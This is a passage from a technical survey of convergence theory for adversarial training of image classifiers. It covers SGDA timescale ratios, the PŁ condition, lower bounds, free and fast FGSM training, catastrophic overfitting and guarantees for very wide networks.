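and the best block length makes it DM√(2Kα). For weakly convex functions, an inner gap of η leaves a floor of order Kη under the squared gradient of the Moreau envelope. Keeping that floor below ε² takes α of order ε⁴/(K³D²M²), and the number of steps grows to order 1/ε⁶. The timescale ratio is then of order 1/ε⁴. To extend the block argument to sampled gradients, Lin and colleagues bound their mean squared length by M² + σ². The total rises to order 1/ε⁸, this time with single samples, so halving ε multiplies the work by about 256. Nested methods with exact gradients need only order 1/ε³, up to logarithms.

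### The PŁ condition in place of concavity

Maher Nouiehed and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, needed neither concavity nor a unique maximiser. They assumed the PŁ condition for the inner problem,

‖∇ₓf(θ, δ)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(θ) − f(θ, δ)),

and took several ascent steps before each descent step. They measured stationarity for the pair (θ, δ). To make the gradient of F at most of order ε, both partial gradients may have to be as small as ε/κ, so Lin and colleagues translate the result into order κ⁴/ε² exact gradients for strongly concave problems, up to a logarithm.

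The condition removes kinks from F. Let δ⋆ be any worst perturbation at θ, and move θ by h. The gradient in δ, which was zero, now has length at most K‖h‖. By the PŁ condition, the inner gap at δ⋆ is then at most

K²‖h‖²/(2μ) = κK‖h‖²/2.

The gap grows only with ‖h‖², whereas at a kink it would grow in proportion to ‖h‖ for some choice of δ⋆. F is therefore differentiable, and all maximisers δ⋆ give the same gradient with respect to θ. For example, the maximisers of f = θ(δ₁ + δ₂) − (δ₁ + δ₂)²/2 form the line δ₁ + δ₂ = θ, and the gradient with respect to θ is θ at every point on it.

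For SGDA under this condition, Ha tracks the quantity F + (F − f)/8, which combines the outer objective with the inner gap. With a ratio of 16κ², one step lowers it on average by at least

(9/16)α‖∇F(θₜ)‖² − 33κ⁴Kα²σ².

The factor κ⁴ appears because noise enters through the square of the ascent step, β = 16κ²α. Summing over T steps bounds the average squared gradient by a constant times Δ/(αT) + κ⁴Kασ², and the best α gives a total of order

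κ²KΔ/ε² + κ⁴KΔσ²/ε⁴

steps. Each step uses single samples. Junchi Yang and colleagues had obtained the same order for alternating updates in 2022. Strong concavity implies the PŁ condition, so for unconstrained problems this also answers the question that Lin and colleagues left open: single samples achieve 1/ε⁴, at the price of a further factor of κ.

Gao and Liu (2025), in *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems*, obtained order κ⁴/ε⁴ even when the data respond to the model, as when loan applicants change their records to suit a bank's classifier. Their method learns this response during training, assuming it shifts the data by a function of the decision variables, plus fixed noise.

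### Methods that improve on SGDA

*Faster Single-Loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, by Yang and colleagues, also introduced smoothed alternating descent ascent (Smoothed-AGDA). It adds K‖θ − w‖² to the objective, where w is an anchor that slowly follows θ. With w fixed, the objective curves upwards in θ, so the model and the perturbation can converge together. In the version that Ha analyses, the anchor is the slow variable and the ascent step is 1/48 of the descent step, whereas in SGDA the ascent step is the larger one. The total falls to order κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴.

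Smoothed-AGDA makes the partial gradients small, and Ha adds a final stage that turns this into a small gradient of F. That stage adds negligible computation only when ε² is below a constant times KΔ/(κ² ln 2κ), a fraction that is about KΔ/53,000 at κ = 100. The constants in the proof are also far from practical. At κ = 10, the anchor moves at most 1/2,300,000 of the way to θ in each step.

Momentum can improve the dependence on ε. According to Ha, the method of Feihu Huang and colleagues (2025) needs on the order of (κ³σ + κ⁴σ³)/ε³ gradients, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the gradient from each sample is smooth, not just the average. Each sample's noise then changes little between nearby points, so a method can reuse old gradients to reduce it. Haoyuan Cai and colleagues (2026) obtain the same dependence on ε by correcting the momentum with products of second derivatives and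 vectors. Their noise term is of order κ³σ³/ε³, but they bound the average gradient norm rather than its square.

For a finite training set of n examples, Lesi Chen and colleagues (2022) reduce noise in another way. Their method needs on the order of n + √n·κ²/ε² sample gradients, with no 1/ε⁴ term.

### Step sizes and weaker smoothness

In all these theorems, α and β depend on κ, K and often σ, whose values nobody knows for a neural network. Several papers from 2026 address this for strongly concave inner problems.

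Ma, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *Line-search and Adaptive Step Sizes for Nonconvex-strongly-concave Minimax Optimization*, make it possible to test a step before accepting it. Ordinary line search checks whether the objective has fallen, but f can fall because the perturbation got worse, and computing F requires a full attack. They use

h(θ, δ) = f(θ, δ) + (b/2)‖∇ₓf(θ, δ)‖², with b > 1/μ.

The PŁ inequality implies that h ≥ f + bμ(F − f) ≥ F, with h = F when δ is the worst perturbation. Minimising h over both variables therefore gives the same solutions as the original problem. For f = θδ − δ²/2 and b = 2, h equals θ²/2 + (θ − δ)²/2, which is the worst-case loss plus a penalty for the distance between δ and the maximiser. With exact gradients, the line search takes order 1/ε² iterations, and a second version does not require the value of μ.

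*Orthogonal Updates for the Win* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the step sizes from the gradients seen so far. The perturbation's step shrinks as its past gradients accumulate. The model's step depends on the larger of the two accumulated totals, so the model slows down while the perturbation is still changing quickly. The method takes order 1/ε⁴ steps, or 1/ε³ with variance reduction, and doesn't need any problem constants as inputs. In experiments that included robust image classification, it was much less sensitive to the initial step size than existing methods.

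Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, relax the smoothness assumption by letting the curvature grow with the length of the gradient. Their method averages past gradients and gives every model step the same length α, so the maximiser moves at most κα per step, however steep the loss is. With batches of constant size, the method needs on the order of (1/ε⁴)·log(1/(εp)) gradients to succeed with probability 1 − p, whereas earlier methods for this setting needed batches of order 1/ε². The theorem requires the initial perturbation to be close to its maximiser.

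### What no method can avoid

Siqi Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that, with exact gradients and a strongly concave inner problem, first-order methods need at least order √κ/ε² gradients, which limits how much further such improvements could go. Lu and Mei (2024), in *A first-order method for nonconvex-strongly-concave constrained minimax optimization*, match this up to a logarithm with a nested, accelerated method that makes both partial gradients small. But their bound contains the factor 3,397, so its better order guarantees no saving at κ = 100. There, its leading term is about 384,000·KΔ/ε² before the logarithm, compared with 320,000·KΔ/ε² in the tracking proof above.

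Under the PŁ condition alone, Siyu Pan and Jiajin Li (2026) raised the lower bound to order κ/ε², which Smoothed-AGDA achieves. For noisy gradients, Haochuan Li and colleagues (2021) proved a lower bound of order √κ/ε² + κ^(1/3)σ²/ε⁴ under strong concavity. No method above comes close to this bound's dependence on κ under the same noise assumptions.

In October 2026, Ha settled how well SGDA itself can do under the PŁ condition. The theorem covers every fixed timescale ratio and every sequence of step sizes that never increases and is set in advance, even if the user knows K, κ, Δ, σ and T. For accuracies small enough, some problem always forces order

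κ²KΔ/ε² + κ⁴KΔσ²/ε⁴

steps, the same as the upper bound. The proof uses different hard problems for large and small ratios.

#### Ratios of order κ² or more

When the ratio β/α is large, the model moves slowly. In Ha's first problem, it must travel along a long corridor where F has constant slope G and no adversary is involved. Over T steps the model travels αTG and the loss falls by αTG². If the loss can fall by at most Δ in total, the corridor can be long enough to contain all T steps when G² is about Δ/(αT). Stable ascent limits β to order 1/K, so a ratio of κ² limits α to order 1/(κ²K). Reaching a gradient norm of ε then takes order κ²KΔ/ε² steps.

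The second problem, f = (K + μ)(θδ − δ²)/4, shows why a larger β can't be used to speed up the model. Its maximiser is θ/2. When β is 8/(K + μ), an ascent step multiplies the distance to the maximiser by −3 if θ barely moves. From θ = 1 and δ = 0, the perturbation goes to 2, then −4, then 14. This problem is strongly concave, and the corridor has no inner variable, so the κ²/ε² term also holds under strong concavity for ratios of order κ² or more.

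The noise term comes from a third problem, in which a brief error in the perturbation causes a lasting error in the model. Its core is

f = Kza − (K/(2κ))·(a² + (a + b + s)²),

with one model variable z, two perturbation variables a and b, and a shift s. The worst perturbation is a = κz and b = −κz − s, so F = κKz²/2 whatever the shift is. Suppose that all variables are at zero when a shift s > 0 appears. Only b has to change, but the ascent step also pushes a below zero for a while. During that time the descent step moves z away from its minimum, by about κs divided by the timescale ratio. Once b has adjusted, z returns slowly. The return takes longer than the disturbance by a factor of about the ratio divided by κ².

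In the full construction, a random error of ±σ in one ascent gradient causes such a shift permanently, of size √κ·βσ. Every training step disturbs a new set of coordinates, so the errors accumulate. A larger α shortens the time in the corridor but increases these errors, and the best choice of α gives κ⁴σ²/ε⁴.

This third problem is not concave. The maximisers of a concave function form a convex set, so the midpoint between any two of them is also a maximiser. Here, errors of +σ and −σ produce the same shift, so there are worst perturbations on both sides of the original one, but the point midway between them is not a worst perturbation. The result of Lin and colleagues is consistent with this, since it requires only κ³σ²/ε⁴ samples with large batches and strong concavity.

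#### Ratios below order κ²

For smaller ratios, Ha constructs a cycle, following an example by Jean-Christophe Mourrat (2026). The model has two parameters, and θ can travel around the unit circle forever even though the outer objective, F(θ) = ‖θ‖²/2, is about as easy to minimize as possible. The perturbation lags behind by a quarter turn, so the gradient used in training has the right length but is at a right angle to the true one. Ascent reduces the inner gap at a rate of 1, and the movement of θ increases it at the same rate, so the gap stays at 5/4.

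The cycle attracts nearby paths, so sufficiently small discrete steps stay close to it. Adding another perturbation coordinate lets Ha handle large initial steps. The basic cycle has a ratio of 1. Rescaling the variables produces any larger ratio, but the PŁ constant shrinks as the inverse square root of the ratio. A problem with condition number κ can therefore contain a cycle for ratios up to a constant times κ². The gradient stays large at every step, even without noise.

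This problem is not concave either. At one point of the cycle, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the first two perturbation coordinates has rows (−1, −3) and (−3, −4). One of its eigenvalues is about +0.85, so the objective curves upwards along the corresponding eigenvector. For strongly concave problems, Ha's theorem therefore leaves open the ratios between order κ and order κ². Its constant is unspecified, so it doesn't give a usable threshold for a particular κ. It also doesn't cover step sizes that rise again or become negative.

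#### The bounds at κ = 10 and κ = 100

The ratio in Ha's upper bound, 16κ², is 1,600 at κ = 10 and 160,000 at κ = 100. The next table gives the dominant term for noisy gradients, with K, Δ and σ set to 1 and ε set to 0.001. It omits constants and logarithms, so only comparisons between entries are meaningful.

| Method or bound | Assumption on the inner problem | Order | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
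| SGDA, single samples | PŁ | κ⁴/ε⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁰ |
| SGDA, large batches | strongly concave | κ³/ε⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Smoothed-AGDA | PŁ | κ²/ε⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Momentum (Huang and colleagues) | PŁ, each sample smooth | κ⁴/ε³ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Lower bound (Li and colleagues) | strongly concave | κ^(1/3)/ε⁴ | 2 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² |

Momentum does better than Smoothed-AGDA at κ = 10 but worse at κ = 100, because it has an advantage only when ε is below about 1/κ². With exact gradients, SGDA needs on the order of 10⁸ steps at κ = 10 and 10¹⁰ at κ = 100, while Smoothed-AGDA needs on the order of 10⁷ and 10⁸.

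### One perturbation for every image

These theorems assume that each sample gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole adversarial variable, with variance at most σ². In adversarial training, a sampled image provides a gradient only for its own perturbation. The other perturbations stay fixed while the model changes.

We can put the problem into the standard form by joining all n perturbations into one long vector. The objective is an average over the images, so each perturbation affects only 1/n of it, and the curvature in that perturbation falls from μ to μ/n. The condition number in the theorem then becomes nκ. Measuring the perturbations in units √n times larger restores κ, but the variance of the sampled ascent gradient grows to about n times the average squared input gradient, so the bound still depends on the size of the training set.

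The tracking error explains this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 an image comes up about once every 391 steps. Its perturbation improves by one ascent step per visit, but the maximiser can move during all of the roughly 391 model steps between visits. Keeping the same tracking error would require an α about 391 times smaller, and training would take about 391 times as many steps. The nested loop avoids this dependence on n by computing a new perturbation whenever an image comes up, which adds only a logarithmic factor to κ²/ε⁴ when the inner problem is strongly concave.

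Storing perturbations also takes memory, though the 154 million numbers needed for CIFAR-10 are manageable. But training pipelines usually crop and flip images at random, so an old perturbation no longer lines up with the image.

Lin and colleagues tested simultaneous updates on the penalty problem of Sinha and colleagues, with one perturbation for each image. They trained convolutional networks with ELU units on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with γ = 0.4 and γ = 1.3. The nested baseline took 20 ascent steps per model step, both with step size 0.001. The simultaneous method used the same ascent step size but lowered the model's to 0.00005, for a ratio of 20. It reached higher test accuracy in the same time on all three datasets, by the most on CIFAR-10. But the two methods also differed in the model's step size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect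 of simultaneous updates. A ratio of 20 equals κ² only for κ ≈ 4.5, and the experiment measured accuracy, not the gradient norm that the theorem bounds.

Ha's theorems also let δ range over the whole space in the inner problem, which suits a penalty on the size of δ but not a fixed radius. The PŁ condition also rules out separate local maxima of unequal height, like those Mądry and colleagues found.

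### "Free" adversarial training

Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, found a practical compromise between the nested loop and simultaneous updates. One backward pass through a network can give the gradient with respect to the parameters and the gradient with respect to the input at little extra cost. PGD training discards the parameter gradient during the attack. Free adversarial training uses both:

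1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation.
2. Compute both gradients in one backward pass.
3. Update the parameters by a descent step, and the perturbation by a signed ascent step, clipped to the allowed radius.
4. Repeat the last two steps on the same batch several times, then move to the next batch and keep the perturbation as its starting point.

If each batch is used eight times in a row, eight backward passes give eight model updates, whereas seven-step PGD needs all eight passes for one update. Shafahi and colleagues also divide the number of epochs by the number of repetitions, so the whole run takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

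Within the repetitions on one batch, the method closely resembles SGDA, and the perturbation is updated at each repetition instead of once per epoch. Between batches it is closer to a nested loop, because a perturbation made for other images is only a starting point. How much eight steps reduce the inner gap depends on the condition number κ. For plain gradient ascent on a strongly concave problem, eight steps are guaranteed to reduce the gap to at most 43% of its initial value at κ = 10, but only to at most 92% at κ = 100.

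The SGDA theorems do not cover this method because its ascent steps use only the sign of the gradient, it carries perturbations over from one image to another, and its repeated steps on the same batch do not use independent gradient samples. Repeating each batch more times improves the perturbation but also fits the model more closely to that batch before training moves to the next one.

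## What inexact inner solvers do when neural networks are trained

Nobody can compute the inner gap η of an attack except on very small networks, because this requires the true worst-case loss. Experimenters instead compare the training attack with stronger attacks, which gives a lower bound on η, and track how that bound changes during training.

### Many maxima with similar losses

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times and found many separate maxima with similar losses and no outliers. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. This was true for both normally and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will find much worse perturbations than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

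They acknowledged that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist, and random restarts are a poor way to rule one out. If one start in 100,000 leads to it, 100,000 restarts have a 37% chance of missing it. The chance of finding it can be far lower on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 pixel values, because a region half as wide as the allowed set in every coordinate fills only 1/2³⁰⁷² of that set.

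Stronger attacks find more errors. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 93.2% of test images correctly under one 40-step attack, but 89.3% under 100-step attacks from 20 starting points. The single attack therefore missed a harmful perturbation on at least 3.9% of the images. FGSM training left a much larger gap on CIFAR-10, where a narrower network, like the wide one, fell to 0.0% accuracy against PGD. With PGD training, the narrower network kept 43.7% accuracy against 20 steps, close to the wide one's 45.8%. Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre, Cevher and colleagues later tested a network that kept 70.7% accuracy at the same radius against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

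### A measure of how far the attack has converged

The loss an attack reaches does not reveal how much further it could climb. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure that does, at least locally, and called it the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let q be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current perturbation δ. FOSC is the largest increase that this gradient promises for any move within the allowed set:

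c(δ) = max { q·(u − δ) : no coordinate of u exceeds r in size }.

The term q·δ does not depend on u. To maximise q·u, we set each coordinate of u to r or −r according to the sign of q, as FGSM does, which gives r‖q‖₁. Therefore

c(δ) = r‖q‖₁ − q·δ = Σⱼ |qⱼ|·(r − δⱼ·sign(qⱼ)).

Each pixel contributes to c the size of its slope times the distance it can still move uphill. For q = (2, −1), r = 0.1 and δ = (0.1, 0), the first pixel is already at its limit and the second can still move by 0.1, so c = 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The measure c is zero when every pixel either has no slope or can't move any further uphill.

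If the loss is concave in δ, its graph lies below every tangent plane, so the true maximum exceeds the current loss by at most c. FOSC is then an upper bound on η that an attack can compute as it runs. Without concavity, this bound can fail. In the earlier example θδ + δ², with δ between −1 and 1 and θ = 0.5, the attack can stop at δ = −1, where the slope is −1.5. There c = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, although the loss is 0.5 and the true maximum is 1.5.

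### The convergence theorem and its floor

Wang and colleagues used FOSC to state a theorem for a fixed radius. They assumed the smoothness constants A and B from the penalty method, a loss that is strongly concave in the perturbation throughout the allowed set, and a variance of at most σ² for gradients at exact maximisers. If every attack reaches a FOSC of at most c, then with a suitable constant step size

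average of E‖∇F(θ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2B²c/μ,

where L = A + B²/μ and Δ is the initial robust loss minus its minimum.

The floor comes from the distance between the perturbation found, δ̂, and the true maximiser δ⋆. Strong concavity gives

μ‖δ̂ − δ⋆‖² ≤ (∇ₓg(θ, δ̂) − ∇ₓg(θ, δ⋆))·(δ⋆ − δ̂) ≤ c.

The second inequality holds because the part with the gradient at δ̂ is at most c by definition, and the other part is at most zero, since no allowed direction leads uphill from δ⋆. So the squared gradient bias is at most B²c/μ. Separating this bias from the sampling noise in the proof doubles the bias term. The result has the same form as the penalty method's floor, with a computable c in place of the unknown η.

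### Is the loss strongly concave inside the ball?

A strongly concave function has only one maximiser, but Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima. They also found that the loss was convex along the line between two maxima, highest at the ends and clearly lower in the middle, which contradicts the assumption of strong concavity even more directly. Under that assumption, the loss at the midpoint of two perturbations a distance D apart exceeds the average of the losses at the ends by at least μD²/8. Two random perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image at r = 8/255 (pixel values between 0 and 1) have D² ≈ 2, so the loss at their midpoint should exceed that average by at least about μ/4.

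For ReLU networks the assumption fails without any experiment. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its class scores are linear functions of the input plus constants. The cross-entropy loss is

log Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ) − score of the correct class,

which is convex in the scores and therefore convex in the input throughout each region. A strongly concave function cannot be convex on any region, however small the radius.

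Wang and colleagues justified their assumption by its link with the penalty method, but the concavity there comes from the penalty term, which the fixed-radius problem lacks. A smaller ball does make the attack easier, as they claimed, but the reason is that the loss becomes closer to linear. For an exactly linear loss, FGSM finds the maximum and c equals η. How close the loss is to linear inside the ball matters a great deal for one-step attacks.

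### Weak attacks early, accurate attacks late

FOSC is still useful as a measurement. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255 and sorted adversarial examples by their FOSC value c. Accuracy fell almost linearly as c approached zero. When they fixed the attack's step size at r/6 and raised the number of steps from 10 to 40, the final robustness hardly changed. With 20 steps, r/2 and r/4 worked best of the step sizes they tried.

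They also found that PGD easily reached low values of c at epoch 10 but did so less often at epochs 60 and 100. Suspecting that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on, they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust, and the share of attacks late in training with c below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

Their full method stops the attack on each image once c falls below a threshold, which declines linearly from 0.5 to zero by epoch 100. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the C&W attack (after Carlini and Wagner), which maximises a different loss.

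| Network | Training attack | Clean images | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | constant strength | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Eight layers | weak to strong | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide residual network | constant strength | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide residual network | weak to strong | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The gain is two to three points against PGD but at most one point against C&W, so part of it may be specific to the attack used in training. The constant-strength figures for the wide network come from Mądry and colleagues' published results. The gain also shrank when Wang and colleagues reduced the training radius to 2/255.

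The convergence theorem does not explain this benefit. If c varies during training, the same proof gives a floor proportional to the average of c. The declining threshold permits an average of about 0.21, whereas an attack that was accurate from the start would keep the average near zero. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee for the schedule, even though the schedule produced a better network. The bound covers only how close to stationary the parameters are, not which of many stationary points training reaches or how well the network performs on new images.

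### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that weak attacks can work throughout training, not just early on. They started FGSM from a random point in the allowed set, took a step of 1.25r and clipped the result. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups. The table shows accuracy at r = 8/255 under a test attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

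| Training attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One step of r from the clean image | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 38.86% |
| One step of r from a random start | 44.01% |
| One step of 1.25r from a random start | 46.06% |
| One step of 2r from a random start | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 50.69% |

The zeros come from a sudden failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes moderately robust, and then its accuracy against PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. Their early stopping ends the run when PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images collapses.

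*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measured the collapse in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at r = 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack was nearly as good as the longer one. Then accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Training thus caused the lower bound on the inner gap to grow abruptly.

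A small example shows how minimising the loss at an inexact perturbation can open the gap. Let

g(θ, δ) = 2 + δ − θδ³,

with θ between 0 and 3 and δ between −1 and 1. At the clean input, δ = 0, the slope in δ is always 1, so FGSM always returns δ = 1. The loss there is 3 − θ, and training increases θ.

| θ | Loss under FGSM | True worst loss | Inner gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
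| 1 | 2 | 2.38 | 0.38 |
| 4/3 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly up to θ = 1/3. Above that, the worst perturbation moves inside the interval, and above θ = 4/3 it jumps to δ = −1. The gradient at the perturbation FGSM finds is then −1, while the true gradient is +1, so each step that lowers the FGSM loss raises the robust loss by the same amount. Training ends with an FGSM loss of zero and the highest possible robust loss.

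PGD with small steps and uniformly random starts does much better on this function. Some runs reach the interior maximum, where the gradient in θ is negative, and others reach δ = −1, where it is positive. The two effects balance at θ ≈ 0.87, where the robust loss is 2.41, close to its minimum of 2.33. The attack is still inexact, but its errors no longer all push θ in the same direction.

### What the random start does

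Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the ball, whereas plain FGSM produces them only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a network on perturbations found by ten-step PGD and then moved to the corners. Its accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary ten-step PGD, so perturbations inside the ball are not essential.

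They argued instead that the random start makes perturbations shorter, and that the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. The effect on length is easy to calculate. Each coordinate starts uniformly between −r and r, moves by β in the direction of the gradient's sign, and stops at the boundary. If the sign does not depend on the starting point, the mean square of its final value is

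r²/3 + β²/2 − β³/(6r)

for β up to 2r. At β = 1.25r this is 0.79r², so the typical perturbation is 0.89 times as long as one at a corner. At r = 8/255 that corresponds to plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with exactly that step and no randomness, and reached 45.4% with early stopping. The random start gave 45.6%, and plain FGSM with the full step gave 36.4%. At β = 2r the formula gives r², the full length, which fits the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw at that step size.

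Shorter steps delay the collapse but don't prevent it. With the recommended step of 1.25r, random starts raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was 0%. At 16/255, early stopping preserved 22.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. The collapse also returns with longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

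### Remedies for the collapse

FGSM is exact for a linear loss, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked how close to linear the loss was. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine of the angle between the input gradients at the clean image and at a random point in the ball. It is 1 for a linear loss and near zero when the two gradients are almost perpendicular. Gradient alignment fell sharply when the network collapsed. The same failure occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer, so depth is not the cause. In that network, one filter was enough to make the loss strongly nonlinear around the images.

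GradAlign adds a term to the training loss that rewards high gradient alignment. This changes the model so that the one-step FGSM attack stays accurate, which avoids the need for a stronger attack that takes more computation. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at the larger radii tested, and its results came close to those of ten-step PGD training. "Free" adversarial training did collapse in the same experiments.

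*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes another remedy: watch for the collapse and switch to PGD for a few batches when it begins. With this remedy, FGSM training without random starts stayed robust overall, although it overfitted and recovered several times. FGSM with random starts and no PGD collapsed permanently after around 15,000 batches. An accurate attack is apparently needed only occasionally, as long as it is used when the collapse begins.

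Wong and colleagues used an exact solver, integer programming, to test small MNIST networks trained with single-step FGSM from random starts and with 40-step PGD. They verified that no perturbation of size 0.1 could cause a misclassification on 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. PGD attacks had failed on 97.5% and 97.7%, so they missed a harmful perturbation on at most about 1% of images. The networks were trained with a radius of 0.3, but the integer programs took too long to solve at that size.

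### Worst perturbations that jump

Even an exact attack leaves the robust loss with kinks where the worst perturbation changes abruptly. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how these grow with the radius. Their bound on the change in the gradient of F between two parameter values has the same form as the one by Cao and colleagues:

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2rB.

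The second term limits the size of a jump.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a one-parameter classifier with loss log(1 + exp(θx)) and input x = 1. For a perturbation radius r, the worst input is 1 + r when θ is positive and 1 − r when θ is negative, so the robust loss has slope (1 + r)/2 just to the right of zero and (1 − r)/2 just to the left. At r = 0.6 these slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, and training can still reduce the loss by moving θ below zero. At r = 1.2 they are 1.1 and −0.1, so the robust loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the classifier's output does not depend on its input. Liu and colleagues proved that the same happens to every linear classifier once the radius is large enough.

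To look for jumps in real networks, they shifted the parameters of a trained CIFAR-10 network slightly in opposite directions and compared the PGD perturbations at the two ends. Along random directions, the perturbations stayed very similar. Along the direction in which the robust loss curved most, they became much less similar as the shift grew. The comparison uses the perturbations PGD finds, so part of the change may come from the attack switching between local maxima while the true worst perturbation does not change. But training uses the gradient at the perturbation PGD finds, and that gradient jumps whether or not the true worst perturbation changes.

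The sampled gradients late in training are consistent with this. Their norm fell almost to zero in ordinary training, but stayed larger the larger the radius was. Liu and colleagues also proved that, after many steps of suitable size, the gradient norm exceeds 4rB with probability below 1/3 and 10rB with probability below 5%. They concluded that training with r > 0 is not guaranteed to reach a critical point. This is true if reaching one requires the gradient to become small, but gradient descent on |θ| also fails that test. Davis and Drusvyatskiy had shown that, with exact attacks, smoothness in θ is enough for the gradient of the Moreau envelope to become small. Gradients can stay large because the parameters keep crossing a kink close to a good solution.

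A larger radius also slowed the start of training, when gradients were small and the parameters barely left their initial region. Liu and colleagues therefore increased the radius gradually, which again weakens the adversary early on. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a linear increase reduced the error of an 18-layer network from 57.3% to 55.7% under a 100-step attack with automatic step sizes. They also combined three models saved during a run with periodic learning rates. This reduced the error to 50.3% with a constant radius and 49.7% with the gradual increase, so most of the improvement from 57.3% to 49.7% came from combining models.

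### Guarantees for very wide networks

Other proofs need no assumptions about how the loss depends on δ. If a network has very many units in each layer, small changes to its initial weights are enough to fit the data, and its output is almost linear in the weights over such small changes. The loss is then almost convex in θ for each fixed perturbation, however irregular it is in δ.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used this to analyse training against an arbitrary attack. Let δ̂ₜ be the perturbation found at step t, vₜ the gradient there, and θ° the parameters with the smallest robust loss near the initial weights. Near-convexity gives

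g(θₜ, δ̂ₜ) − g(θ°, δ̂ₜ) ≤ vₜ·(θₜ − θ°) + a small error.

As in the convex case, the gradient steps make the average of the right-hand side small. The loss of θ° at δ̂ₜ can't exceed its worst-case loss. So for long enough training,

average loss at the perturbations found ≤ F(θ°) + ε,

where ε is now the permitted excess loss. The left-hand side contains no maximum over perturbations. The robust loss at θₜ is the loss at the perturbation found plus the inner gap, so a guarantee for it needs the average gap η added on the right, which restores the earlier bound for convex losses.

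The theorem therefore guarantees robustness only against the attack used in training, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It also applies to an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged, in which case it guarantees only a low loss on clean images. The theorem is consistent with results like that of the wide FGSM-trained network, which scored 95% against FGSM and 0% against PGD.

For a ReLU network with H layers and d input coordinates, the theorem requires a width of order

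max(R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, d²),

where R sets how far the weights may move from their initial values. With R = 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10²³ units per layer, leaving out constants. The algorithm must also project the weights back into the permitted region after each step. For two-layer networks with smooth units, a width of order R⁴/ε² is enough and the projection is unnecessary.

A small F(θ°) requires a robust network to exist close to the initial weights. For two-layer networks with squared ReLUs, Gao and colleagues could prove this only for widths that grow exponentially with d. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed that exponential dependence for two-layer networks with ordinary ReLUs. They scaled all inputs to length 1 and assumed that any two training examples are at least s apart, with s > 2r. The required width is then polynomial in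 d and in

(n/ε) raised to the power 1/(s(s − 2r)).

For random inputs in high dimensions, s is about 1.22, and with r = 0.05 the exponent is 0.73. If the closest pair is only 0.2 apart, the exponent is 50, and for n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1 the expression is about 10²⁸⁵. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues found that nearly all images in a sample of 500 from CIFAR-10 were reasonably far from their nearest neighbour, and they suggest leaving out the few exceptions. Their guarantee, too, covers only the training attack, and it holds for at least one of the parameter vectors visited, not necessarily the last.

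Gao and colleagues also showed that robustness requires larger models. A family of classifiers needs a VC dimension (a standard measure of its flexibility) of at least n to fit any labels on n separated points, and at least on the order of nd to fit them robustly. This is consistent with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which small networks failed.

### A higher loss is not always an error

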